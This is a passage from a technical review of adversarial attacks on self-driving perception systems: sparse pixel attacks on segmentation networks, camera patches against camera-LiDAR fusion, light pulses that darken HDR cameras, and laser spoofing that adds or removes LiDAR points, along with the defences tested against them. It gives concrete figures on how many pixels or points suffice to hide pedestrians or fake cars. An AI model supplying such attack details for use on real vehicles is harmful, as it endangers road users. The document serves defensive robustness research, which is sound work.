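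The pixel counts assume images of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels (2,097,152 in total). This is the original size of Cityscapes images and the test size in the example configuration of *Tutorial 1* for MMSegmentation, the software library that supplied the trained networks. Some studies shrink the images. Arnab and colleagues halved both sides to save memory, and at that size 3.53 per cent would be about 18,500 pixels. At either size, the attack changes thousands of pixels, far more than the ten colour pixels in the (10, 40) example.

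An mIoU of 0.057 is close to useless. If road fills a third of a scene, a network that labels everything as road scores 0.33 on one class and zero on the other 18, for an mIoU of about 0.02. Changing one pixel in 28 can do this much damage because the changes are spread across the image. If 3.53 per cent of the pixels change at random positions, about 83 per cent of all 7 × 7 windows contain at least one changed pixel, so a convolutional network receives few parts of the scene unaltered.

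In a comparison on DeepLabV3 where RFPAR and SegPAR both used the old reward, the class-by-class search sharply lowered the IoU of small classes (traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and riders) within about 200 queries. Losing accuracy on these classes is worse for a driving system than an equal loss on sky or buildings.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helped considerably. Song and colleagues tested versions of PSPNet and DeepLabV3 trained with two such methods. After the attack, these networks kept an mIoU between 0.384 and 0.428 on Cityscapes, although SegPAR changed slightly more pixels than before (4.2 to 4.5 per cent). The training also lowered mIoU on clean images by 0.08 to 0.12. On VOC2012, a dataset of everyday photographs, the benefit was much smaller, with mIoU after the attack rising from about 0.24 to between 0.30 and 0.38. Song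 and colleagues suspect that image size explains part of the difference, because a larger image gives the attacker more places to search with the same number of queries. If so, some of the apparent protection on Cityscapes comes from the query limit and would shrink if the attacker could make more queries.

Song and colleagues also compared SegPAR with white-box attacks. It often beat PGD₀, an older gradient method from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), and came close to sPGD at small pixel budgets. A white-box attacker could also run SegPAR, so these results can't mean that knowing the model is of little use. The white-box attacks had only 200 gradient steps at each of five pixel budgets, and they were designed for images with one label. Song and colleagues conclude that segmentation needs stronger white-box attacks.

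### Why finding the best pixels is hard

The gradient ought to show a white-box attacker which pixels matter most. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why it often doesn't. For a picture with one label, define the margin m as the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If the attacker changes pixel i by v, the gradient gᵢ predicts that the margin changes by gᵢ · v. That prediction is good for tiny changes, but a pixel-count attack moves a pixel all the way to black, white or a pure colour. The error then obeys

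$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \leq \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

where Δm is the true change in the margin, C is the number of colour values per pixel and λᵢ limits how fast the gradient itself changes as pixel i changes. The formula measures colour on a scale from 0 to 1. With C = 3 and λᵢ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.15, so a predicted fall of 0.07 may turn out to be a rise of 0.08.

Measurements on two real classifiers trained to resist attacks show the same problem. Changing the 0.1 per cent of pixels with the largest predicted effect should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, which helped the network. The straight-line prediction was least reliable for these pixels.

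Random search avoids this problem if it keeps only real improvements. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, and changing any of 50 of them would help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of the helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every new set of pixels regardless of its effect, at most about one set in 70 million succeeds. A search that changes one pixel at a time, and keeps the change only when the margin falls, needs about 300 steps.

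*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS). GRS picks new pixels at random, favouring those with a larger predicted effect, and uses the sign of the gradient to set each colour value to its minimum or maximum. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the result is better for the attacker. Removing this check had by far the largest effect of any change to the method, raising the attack's failure rate by 9 to 29 percentage points.

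### What a failed attack proves

The usual test of robustness to attacks that change a limited number of pixels is sparse-AutoAttack. It runs two variants of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. The table gives results for sAT and sTRADES, two classifiers trained on images attacked with sPGD. The attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each test image.

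| Attack | Images still correct, sAT | Images still correct, sTRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sPGD, stronger variant | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

sAT withstands attack on at most 31.9 per cent of the images, and the next attack may lower that figure. In a test with sPGD alone, it appears to withstand attack on three images in four, because training against sPGD made the gradient misleading without removing most of the weaknesses. Random search isn't always the better test. On a transformer for larger pictures, with 50 changed pixels, Sparse-RS left 40.3 per cent of the images correct, the stronger sPGD variant 30.5 per cent and GRS 26.4 per cent.

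The scores on Cityscapes deserve the same caution. Song and colleagues may be right that SegFormer and SETR did better because transformers use context from the whole image, but SegPAR cut SegFormer's mIoU to 0.341 where RFPAR had left 0.566, so much of the network's apparent robustness to RFPAR came from the search failing to find more damaging changes. SegPAR itself had 1,000 queries for an image of two million pixels, while the attacks in the table had 10,000 steps for an image of 1,024 pixels. SETR's 0.481 and the scores of roughly 0.4 for the adversarially trained networks are therefore upper limits on the networks' worst-case scores, and I expect a longer search to lower them.

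### Removing objects from driving video

Song, Ko and Jung also tested RFPAR on object detection, including one randomly chosen video from the driving dataset Argoverse, with frames of 1,920 × 1,200 pixels. Here the attacker sees the detector's confidence scores as well as its boxes, and an object counts as removed when its confidence drops below 0.5. RFPAR removed 94 per cent of the objects that the detector YOLOv8 had found, using an average of 1,906 queries per frame. It reportedly changed 0.10 per cent of the pixels, or about 2,300.

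These figures need careful treatment for two reasons. First, mean average precision, a standard detection score between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.05 on the same video. Song, Ko and Jung attribute the small drop to classes that contain many objects. Another possible reason is that this score usually includes detections with confidence below 0.5, so it still counts a pedestrian whose confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the other measure does not. Second, the reported share of changed pixels may be too low. For COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, they report 2,043 changed colour values, which at three per pixel means at least 681 pixels. COCO images are at most 640 pixels on a side, so at least 0.17 per cent of the image changed, but the reported share is 0.02 per cent. The share reported for Argoverse may have the same problem.

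In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) first look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the detector to find an object, then change only pixels in that set. Their attacks use only the detector's boxes and labels, but performed as well as or better than other black-box methods.

### Colour and depth together

All of these attacks change colour images only. There seems to be no published attack that sets separate limits on the number of scattered pixels changed in a colour image and in a depth image, then searches for the worst combination. The closest match is *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), a white-box study of object detection from camera and LiDAR data. It limits the size of the changes to each sensor's data, not their number, using brightness steps for the camera and metres for the LiDAR points. A mask can also confine the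 changes to one connected region. The joint attacks listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* rely on physical objects or false laser signals. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses "multimodal" to mean models that combine images with text.

Adding a depth budget to SegPAR's optimisation problem would be easy, but the search would be harder because a depth pixel has tens of thousands of possible values, and the most damaging one is not necessarily the smallest or largest. Until someone runs such an attack, nobody knows how few scattered pixels are enough to mislead a road-scene network that uses both camera and depth images.

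### Faulty pixels, stickers and access to the image

Song and colleagues justify limiting the number of changed pixels by citing faulty camera pixels and stickers on road signs. Both occur in practice, but SegPAR's pixel changes don't resemble either of them.

The most common fault is a hot pixel, which adds a false signal that grows with exposure time. According to *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), several surveys of camera defects found no pixels that were completely insensitive to light. In one study at ISO 1600, a high sensitivity setting, 2 to 3 per cent of the defective pixels were fully saturated. At that rate, 74,000 saturated pixels would require at least 2.5 million defective ones, more than a Cityscapes image contains. Faults also stay in the same place from frame to frame, whereas SegPAR picks new positions for every image.

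Each cell in a typical colour sensor measures only one colour, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring cells. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) notes that this step spreads a defect in one cell to other pixels. It also describes faults that blacken or saturate a whole row or column, and a few of those could change thousands of pixels. Such faults are a good reason to test a network against missing lines, but an attacker can't choose where they occur.

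An attacker can choose a sticker's position and colours, but a sticker can't put isolated dots on the sky, the road and every pedestrian at once.

To reproduce SegPAR's changes exactly, an attacker would need access to the digital image between the camera and the network. Someone with that access could replace the whole picture, so the main reason to change only a few pixels would be to avoid notice. Extreme colours make that harder. In an example from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, changing 0.04 per cent of the pixels left clearly visible dots.

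Having to query the network is another obstacle. At ten frames per second, 1,000 queries take 100 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 kilometres. There is also no reason for a car to send its label maps to outsiders. Song, Ko and Jung suggest limiting the number of queries in a short period as a defence against RFPAR. Such a limit wouldn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the network and runs the search offline on a recorded frame. However, the resulting pixels would still have to work on the frames the car records later, and SegPAR optimises each image separately.

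## Attacking only the camera of a fusion system

An attacker who can reach a car's camera but not its LiDAR has a depth budget of zero (r₂ = 0), so the network receives unaltered depth data. Researchers often treat fusion as a defence because the LiDAR data still show the obstacle, but few have tested this assumption. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 attack studies and found that most target a single sensor and only a few target fusion.

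Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-LiDAR networks for 3D object detection by changing only the camera images. Their attacker has white-box access and wants the network to miss objects. They first find the parts of the image where changes most impair detection, then design a printable patch for a suitable surface there.

### Finding the sensitive parts of the image

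The search optimises two things together: a replacement picture p and a mask M. The mask holds values between 0 and 1 that determine how far each block of 2 × 2 pixels moves from the original image x towards p:

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + p \odot M,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}},$$

where L_adv is the mean square of the network's confidence scores, L_mask is the mean square of the mask values, and λ sets the balance between them. Larger changes to the image lower the scores but raise the penalty on the mask. After 2,000 steps the mask remains high only where a change lowers the scores enough to outweigh the penalty, so it serves as a heat map of sensitivity. The penalty discourages widespread changes, as a pixel budget does, but it sets no fixed limit.

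Cheng and colleagues call a network "object-sensitive" if the mask's average value is more than three times as high on detected objects as on the background, and "globally sensitive" otherwise. Four of the six fusion networks were object-sensitive. The other two, both named BEVFusion but developed separately at MIT and Peking University, were globally sensitive, so a pattern on bare road could make them miss pedestrians standing nearby. A map of the regions that support a detection would not reveal this weakness, because the road contains nothing to detect.

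The likely cause is the transformer that both BEVFusion networks use to process the camera image, which lets a patch on the road affect the features of objects some distance away. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the MIT version with a convolutional network in its place, the sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They compared only the heat maps and did not test the retrained network against a road patch.

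### A patch on the road and a patch on a car

The tests used nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras around the car and a LiDAR on the roof. For the road patch, Cheng and colleagues chose a clip in which the car waits at a traffic light. The patch measured 2 × 2.5 metres and lay 7 metres ahead of the car. They optimised it on the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245. For the car patch, they chose a clip with a vehicle driving close ahead and put a 1 × 1 metre patch on its rear, again optimising on one half of the clip and testing on the other. The software projected each patch into the image as a camera would see it.

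| Network | mAP, clean | mAP, road patch | Score of target car, clean | Score of target car, patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
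| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch badly degraded detection in the two globally sensitive networks but barely affected the others. The car patch worked on all of them. It lowered the target's average score across the six fusion networks from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues required for a valid detection, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. The camera-only network's score fell by 90 per cent and the fusion networks' scores by 69 to 89 per cent, so fusion gave only slight protection against this patch.

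Each patch was tested at the same place or with the same vehicle it was designed for, so these results show what a prepared attacker can do at a chosen spot. In the driving simulator CARLA, a road patch optimised with one set of pedestrians also hid other pedestrians, and BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184.

For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch and used a phone on a tripod to photograph three people behind it on a closed road. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs. The patch lowered the average pedestrian score from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original frames, in which other people stood in similar positions. The test did not include a LiDAR scan of the scene with the patch or a car driving toward it.

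### How many pixels the patches cover

The physical set-up allows an estimate of how many pixels the attack changes. A camera with a 70-degree horizontal view and images 1,600 pixels wide, as in nuScenes, has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the road patch, centred 7 metres ahead, covers about 30,000 pixels, or 2 per cent of the 1.44 million in the front image. If the software first shrinks the image to a width of 704 pixels, the patch covers about 5,900. In the two-budget threat model, the attack therefore needs r₂ = 0 and r₁ of roughly 6,000 to 30,000, depending on whether the pixels are counted after or before the image is shrunk.

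Patches on a car can be smaller. Cheng and colleagues tested a patch against DeepInteraction in CARLA at 15 combinations of size and distance, with cameras set up like those in nuScenes. The table adds estimated pixel counts for some of these combinations.

| Patch | Distance | Pixels covered | Score, clean | Score, patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 m | 10 m | 13,100 | 0.643 | 0.127 |
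| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 5 m | 13,100 | 0.711 | 0.146 |
| 1 × 0.5 m | 10 m | 6,500 | 0.643 | 0.242 |
| 1 × 1 m | 15 m | 5,800 | 0.655 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 8 m | 5,100 | 0.682 | 0.191 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 10 m | 3,300 | 0.643 | 0.402 |
| 1 × 0.5 m | 15 m | 2,900 | 0.655 | 0.480 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 15 m | 1,500 | 0.655 | 0.626 |

Across all 15 combinations, the score fell below 0.3 whenever the patch covered about 5,100 pixels (0.35 per cent of the front image) or more, and stayed above 0.3 whenever it covered 3,300 or fewer. At KITTI's focal length of roughly 700 pixels, the same half-metre patch at 8 metres would cover about 1,900 pixels, though nobody has shown that it would work there.

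A patch's position must matter as well as the number of pixels it covers. Cheng and colleagues also tried a larger road patch of 3 × 5 metres against BEVFusion-PKU. It cut mAP by 59 to 71 per cent at distances of 7 to 9 metres, by 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. They suggest that the patch covers too few pixels when it is far away, but at 10 metres it still covers more than 30,000, as many as the smaller patch that succeeded at 7 metres.

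### Why true depth data did not help

Cheng and colleagues explain the failure with a small linear model, similar to the earlier linear score. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of image and LiDAR features. If an image feature has weight w and the attacker shifts it by Δ, the fused feature shifts by wΔ, and the correct LiDAR values do not cancel that shift.

How much a sensor improves a fusion network's score on clean data is a poor guide to how much damage an attack on that sensor can do. BEVFusion-PKU relies mainly on LiDAR, with an mAP on nuScenes of 0.649 with LiDAR alone, 0.227 with cameras alone and 0.679 with both. Adding the cameras raises mAP by only 0.03, yet the road patch lowered it by 0.47 in its test clip. The effect of random noise is also a poor guide. Cheng and colleagues found that randomising camera pixels hurt the fusion networks less than randomising LiDAR points.

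Other pairs of sensors have the same weakness. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a segmentation network that combines colour images of city streets with thermal infrared images. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 steps out of 255, a gradient attack on the colour image alone left the network with 53 per cent of its clean mIoU. Attacking the thermal image alone left 55 per cent, and attacking both left 35 per cent. With changes of up to 40 steps, attacking the colour image alone left 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent left by attacking both.

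Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied a network that recognises household objects from colour and depth. On one of their two datasets, it correctly classified 95.0 per cent of clean images, against 88.7 per cent from colour alone and 82.0 per cent from depth alone. Small changes to the colour image reduced its accuracy to zero, while attacks on the depth image needed larger changes to do the same. With an adversarial patch on the colour image, the network did only slightly better than an ordinary colour-only classifier, and its advantage shrank as the patch grew.

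To explain the difference, Zheng and colleagues measured how similar the features are in different layers of the network. Features computed from depth are more alike across layers than those computed from colour. They conjecture that the colour branch has learned a more complicated function, which small changes can more easily push to a wrong answer. The measurements fit that idea but don't test it, since nobody made the colour features more uniform to see whether robustness improved. The "depth" attack also changed an image of surface normals, with a limit on the change to each value. We can therefore infer little from it about how many depth pixels an attacker would need to change, especially as one false depth can corrupt nine normals.

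Relying on depth alone does not solve the problem. On the second dataset, where many objects have similar shapes, such as balls and oranges, its accuracy was only 40 per cent. A car using only depth would have similar trouble with painted lanes and traffic lights, though depth should be enough to show that something is blocking the road.

### Cameras combined with radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar networks on nuScenes, two for object detection and three for depth estimation, altering one sensor at a time. The table shows how one network of each kind performed under strong vertical motion blur and three radar changes. Higher scores are better for CRN, which detects objects, and lower errors are better for Cam&mmWave, which estimates depth.

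| Change | CRN, mAP before → after | Cam&mmWave, mean error before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 0.473 → 0.354 | 2.04 → 10.42 |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 0.575 → 0.559 | 2.04 → 2.09 |
| Radar: 50% false points added | 0.575 → 0.537 | 2.04 → 2.07 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 0.575 → 0.530 | 2.04 → 2.31 |

CRN's clean score differs between the camera and radar tests, so only the percentage falls are comparable. Its score fell by 25 per cent under the blur and by at most 8 per cent in the radar tests. The 25 per cent figure may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front-camera images. CRN's score levelled off near 0.353 under nearly every strong blur, and the score of the other detector, RADIANT, levelled off similarly near 0.271. The simplest explanation is that the front camera had become almost useless while the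 other cameras still worked.

Many camera-radar detectors first propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards many false radar points, but radar then can't restore an object the camera has missed. In CRN, radar instead helps to place the image features on a top-down map of the scene, and the network then merges the features of both sensors. Even so, Zhou and colleagues judge that all five networks rely mainly on the camera and use radar as a supplement. But the camera and radar attacks they compared weren't matched in strength. None of the radar changes came from a search for the most harmful points, and a blur and a missing radar return can't be measured on a common scale.

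### Ways to change a camera image on the road

Physical attacks on cameras can change a small share of the pixels, as a patch does, or nearly all of them, as a blur does, and a pixel budget describes only the first kind.

| Method | Effect on the image | Pixels changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sticker or printed patch | New pattern on one surface | Few, but more as the car approaches |
| Pattern projected onto an object | New pattern on the lit surface | Few, if the light stays on one object |
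| Light timed to the camera's row-by-row readout | Stripes across the image | Many: 20 rows of a nuScenes image hold 32,000 |
| Steady bright light aimed at the lens | Overexposure | Most |
| Sound that disturbs the image stabiliser | Motion blur | Most |
| Extra lens in front of the camera | Parts of the scene grow or shrink | Most of those seen through the lens |
| Pulsed light aimed at an HDR camera | Darkening or brightening | Usually most |

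An attacker must place stickers and projected patterns on the right object, but can spoil the camera's whole view by shining light at the lens, without knowing anything about the network.

Pulsed light is the newest of these methods. Many cameras produce a high-dynamic-range (HDR) image by merging several exposures of different lengths, on the assumption that the lighting stays the same. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a flashlight pulsing 120 times a second. The pulses add much more light to some exposures than to others, so the merging software has to combine inconsistent images. The attacker needs no access to the camera and doesn't have to synchronise the light exactly with it.

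The pulses made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and a third of a home security camera's frames at least 80 per cent darker than a steady light of equal strength did. Several other cameras produced brighter images instead. More than a quarter of the frames from a camera without HDR were at least 50 per cent darker, so some of the effect doesn't depend on merging exposures.

The method has a short range on the road. In simulation, a 20-watt source at 4 metres changed the image brightness by 80 per cent at night but by only 3.5 per cent in daylight, and the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. Domeke and colleagues also aimed a 2-watt source from 3 metres at a parked car's comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50 per cent darker in 23 per cent of the frames, and the display stopped showing the planned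 path. The researchers did not test a moving car or a system with LiDAR.

A certificate of robustness to changes in a few hundred colour pixels does not cover an image that goes dark. A simpler check can help, because the exposures are inconsistent with one another before the software merges them. In a night-time test with three exposures, Domeke and colleagues discarded the inconsistent one and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent.

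### Training a network for one corrupted sensor

The strongest objection to these attacks is that the networks were never trained to handle them. In ordinary training data, the camera and LiDAR always record the same scene, so a network does not learn what to do when they disagree.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show why clean data can't settle the matter. Suppose the right answer includes 10 times some quantity that both sensors measure. A network can take all 10 parts from the LiDAR, or 5 from each sensor, and both versions are perfect on clean data. If the LiDAR reading is off by 1, however, the answer shifts by 10 in one version and by 5 in the other. Their training method therefore minimises the loss for the worst sensor:

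$$L_{\text{worst}} = \max_i \; L\big(y,\, f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \varepsilon_i, \dots, x_n)\big),$$

where y is the right answer, f is the network and εᵢ is noise added to sensor i alone. Training alternates between clean data and data with one noisy sensor.

They tested the training method on a camera-LiDAR car detector using KITTI data. With strong random noise on whichever sensor hurt the detector more, the method raised average precision on moderately difficult objects from 41.8 to 62.1 per cent. Training with noise on both sensors at once gave only 52.7 per cent. On clean data, the method lowered average precision from 72.7 to 67.1 per cent, though it barely changed the score on easy objects.

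Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested object detection on KITTI with three inputs: a colour image, a depth image from LiDAR and a depth image from stereo cameras. They added a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the features from all three inputs and estimates the probability that each input is false. The detector computes four fused results, one from all three inputs and one with each input left out, and weights them by these probabilities. If the colour features contradict both depth images, the result without colour gets most of the weight.

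The table gives average precision for cars, in per cent. The attacker sees the whole network, including the defence, and may change every value of one input by up to 16 steps out of 256.

| Input attacked | Ordinary fusion | Kim and Ghosh's method | Odd-one-out | Attacked input removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.5 | 71.4 | 90.6 | – |
| Colour | 14.3 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 6.8 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
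| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

The odd-one-out defence recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean data by about 3 points. Training it adjusts only 3.3 per cent of the network's parameters. Kim and Ghosh's method fails here even though Yang and colleagues retrained it on attacked inputs. In the ordinary network, false depth did more damage than false colour, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found. Which sensor is more vulnerable evidently depends on the network and the task.

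I trust the direction of this result more than the exact figure of 85.1. The attack took only ten gradient steps, and a longer or different search might find changes that fool the odd-one-out network too. Yang and colleagues also did not test patches, which change fewer pixels by much larger amounts.

The defence also requires most of its inputs to be uncorrupted. With only a camera and a LiDAR, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Stereo depth may not be a reliable third input, because a sticker in the scene could corrupt it along with the colour image.

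Zheng and colleagues reject suspicious inputs instead of adding a third sensor. Their detector computes the average fused features of each class from clean training images, and rejects an input whose features lie too far from the average of its predicted class. It resisted attacks better than adversarial training did, even attacks designed to evade it, although large enough changes reduced accuracy to zero. They set the threshold to reject 10 per cent of clean inputs, so a car processing ten frames a second would reject about one clean frame every second and would need a safe way to drive without that frame.

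## Laser spoofing of LiDAR: how many depth points an attacker can change

An attacker who fires a laser only at a car's LiDAR changes the depth data but not the camera image, so the colour budget r₁ is zero. In 2017 researchers could add about 10 false points to a scan, and by 2023 they could add more than 6,000. Most published attacks targeted the VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR from 2016 with 16 vertically stacked lasers. Newer sensors make it much harder for an attacker to choose where false points appear, but attacks can still remove thousands of real points from several of them.

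### How a false pulse changes a distance

A LiDAR cannot directly distinguish its own reflected light from another source's pulse at the same wavelength. If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the real reflection and arrives 40 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the sensor records a surface at 6 metres, even when the real one is 30 metres away. By default, many sensors keep only the strongest return for each beam, so they discard the true distance.

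An attacker who sends back each pulse after receiving it can't create a point nearer to the car than the attacking device. However, older LiDARs fire their beams in a fixed sequence, so the attacker can predict the next firing and time a pulse to match it. This synchronised attack can place false points much closer to the car.

The same technique can also remove true points. LiDARs and driving software discard returns from very close to the sensor, because these are often inaccurate or come from the car's own roof. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) measured the cutoff of the VLP-16's internal filter at 40 centimetres. A false return at 20 centimetres replaces the true one and is then filtered out, so the beam produces no point and its pixel in a depth image stays empty.

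An attacker can also remove points without synchronising with the sensor. If the attacker floods the sensor with pulses, some arrive during every measurement, and each beam records a random distance or none. A pedestrian then appears as scattered points instead of an outline.

### Adding a car that isn't there

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked a VLP-16 LiDAR indoors. They added about 100 points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, and 60 of those points appeared reliably. They then digitally inserted the points into road scans from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. None of the angles and shapes they first tried led to a detected obstacle.

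After a computer search found better positions for the spoofed points, Apollo detected a false obstacle just ahead of the car in about 75 per cent of attempts with 60 points. This happened partly because the software grouped false points with real reflections from the ground. One false obstacle made from 20 spoofed points contained 283 points in all. In Apollo's simulator, such an obstacle made the planned speed drop from 43 km/h to zero within a second. The laser and the sensor were real, but the road scans were recordings and nobody attacked a moving car.

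Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the count on the same sensor to 200 points within 10 degrees. They also found a more general weakness. Detectors learn to recognise cars half hidden behind others, which return few points, so they also accept an equally sparse cluster directly ahead, where a real car in full view would return about 2,000 points. With 60 points, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three types of detector. These tests, too, added the points digitally, to about 15,000 KITTI scans.

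A defence called CARLO relies on the fact that laser light can't pass through a solid car. It checks whether a detected box contains too much free space or has true returns behind it, and it cut the attack's success rate to 5.5 per cent. A redesigned detector that makes more use of the view from the sensor's own position cut the rate to 2.3 per cent.

Such a check becomes weaker once an attacker can inject enough points to fill in the whole car. In *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), Jin and colleagues controlled up to 4,200 points. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), their laser could inject points with the right shape and position to create or hide objects. They aimed it by hand from up to 15 metres away. In the moving test, the two vehicles drove in parallel at similar speeds.

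In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) spoofed 6,523 points indoors at 2 metres and 6,514 outdoors in daylight at 10 metres, both on a VLP-16 LiDAR. The points covered more than 80 degrees. A car just ahead fills about 15 degrees, so an attacker with this much control can copy its full outline and no longer has to rely on the detector mistaking a sparse cluster of points for a car. In simulated KITTI scenes with realistic spoofing errors, five detectors detected the false car in 80 to 100 per cent of cases.

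### Removing a pedestrian who is

Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one, because the attacker only has to cover it. In their removal study, Cao and colleagues reliably erased all the VLP-16's points across a 45-degree angle, indoors at a distance of 2.5 metres. The sensor records about 80 points per degree, so they removed about 3,600 points.

The attack also hid a pedestrian who walked 4 metres in front of a stationary LiDAR. While the person was inside the attacked region, Autoware, another open-source driving system, found no points to group into an obstacle. When the LiDAR was on a car moving at about 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90 per cent of a traffic cone's points 92.7 per cent of the time.

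The attack removed fewer points at longer distances, and fewer by day than at night. Cao and colleagues suspected that infrared light from the sun was partly responsible. The nine-sensor study by Sato and colleagues suggests that the equipment was the cause instead. They removed 6,621 points using the same method with a better-focused beam, and their injection tests showed no comparable loss outdoors. The 10-metre range in the earlier work was therefore a limit of one device, and defenders can't assume that it applies to other equipment.

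An intact camera image did not make up for missing LiDAR points in tests of three camera-LiDAR fusion systems. Cao and colleagues chose 200 pedestrians and vehicles from KITTI that a detector had found with high confidence, then digitally deleted their LiDAR points. The table gives the share of objects detected.

| Fusion system | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, 8° removed | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, 24° removed |
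| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Autoware confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so fooling either sensor is enough to hide something. This is the "both must agree" rule from the late fusion example. The results for the other two systems are harder to interpret because a detection counted only if the predicted 3D box closely matched the true one, and a camera alone often can't place a box that accurately. When Cao and colleagues averaged over looser and stricter matching rules, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29 per cent of the vehicles, so it sometimes detected an object but put its box in the wrong place.

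False points can also mislead camera-LiDAR fusion without hiding anything. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes an attack by Pajic and colleagues that adds a few points in front of or behind a nearby car. The points lie in the same direction from the sensor as the car, so they are consistent with the camera image, but they can shift the car's perceived position by several metres.

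### Random timing and coded pulses

Two features of newer LiDARs interfere with spoofing, although manufacturers added them to stop nearby LiDARs from disturbing one another. One is timing randomisation, which slightly varies when each pulse leaves so that an attacker can't predict it. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts a point by 15 centimetres. Sato and colleagues measured variations large enough to shift a point by up to 5 metres on one sensor and 191 metres on another.

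Pulse fingerprinting appears to work by sending two pulses for each measurement and varying the gap between them. The sensor accepts a return only if it has the same gap. The table shows the results for six of the LiDARs in the nine-sensor study. The "removed" columns refer to flooding, which needs no synchronisation.

| LiDAR | Protection | Points added | Points removed | Share removed within the attacked angle |
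| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
| VLP-32c | Fires two beams at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

An attacker could not draw a car with the Horizon's 19,182 false points, because random timing scattered them along their beams. Only the VLP-16 let the attacker choose a full pattern. On the VLP-32c, each false pulse hit two beams and gave both the same distance. The OS1-32 did well because the researchers had no laser suited to its unusual wavelength.

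Random timing lowered the average success of adding a false car to between 16 and 34 per cent, depending on the detector. But a detector trained on nuScenes still accepted the false car every time, because it could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. This sensitivity also made it harder to hide real cars from nuScenes-trained detectors by removing points. Tuning a detector to ignore sparse clusters therefore makes false cars less likely but hidden cars more likely.

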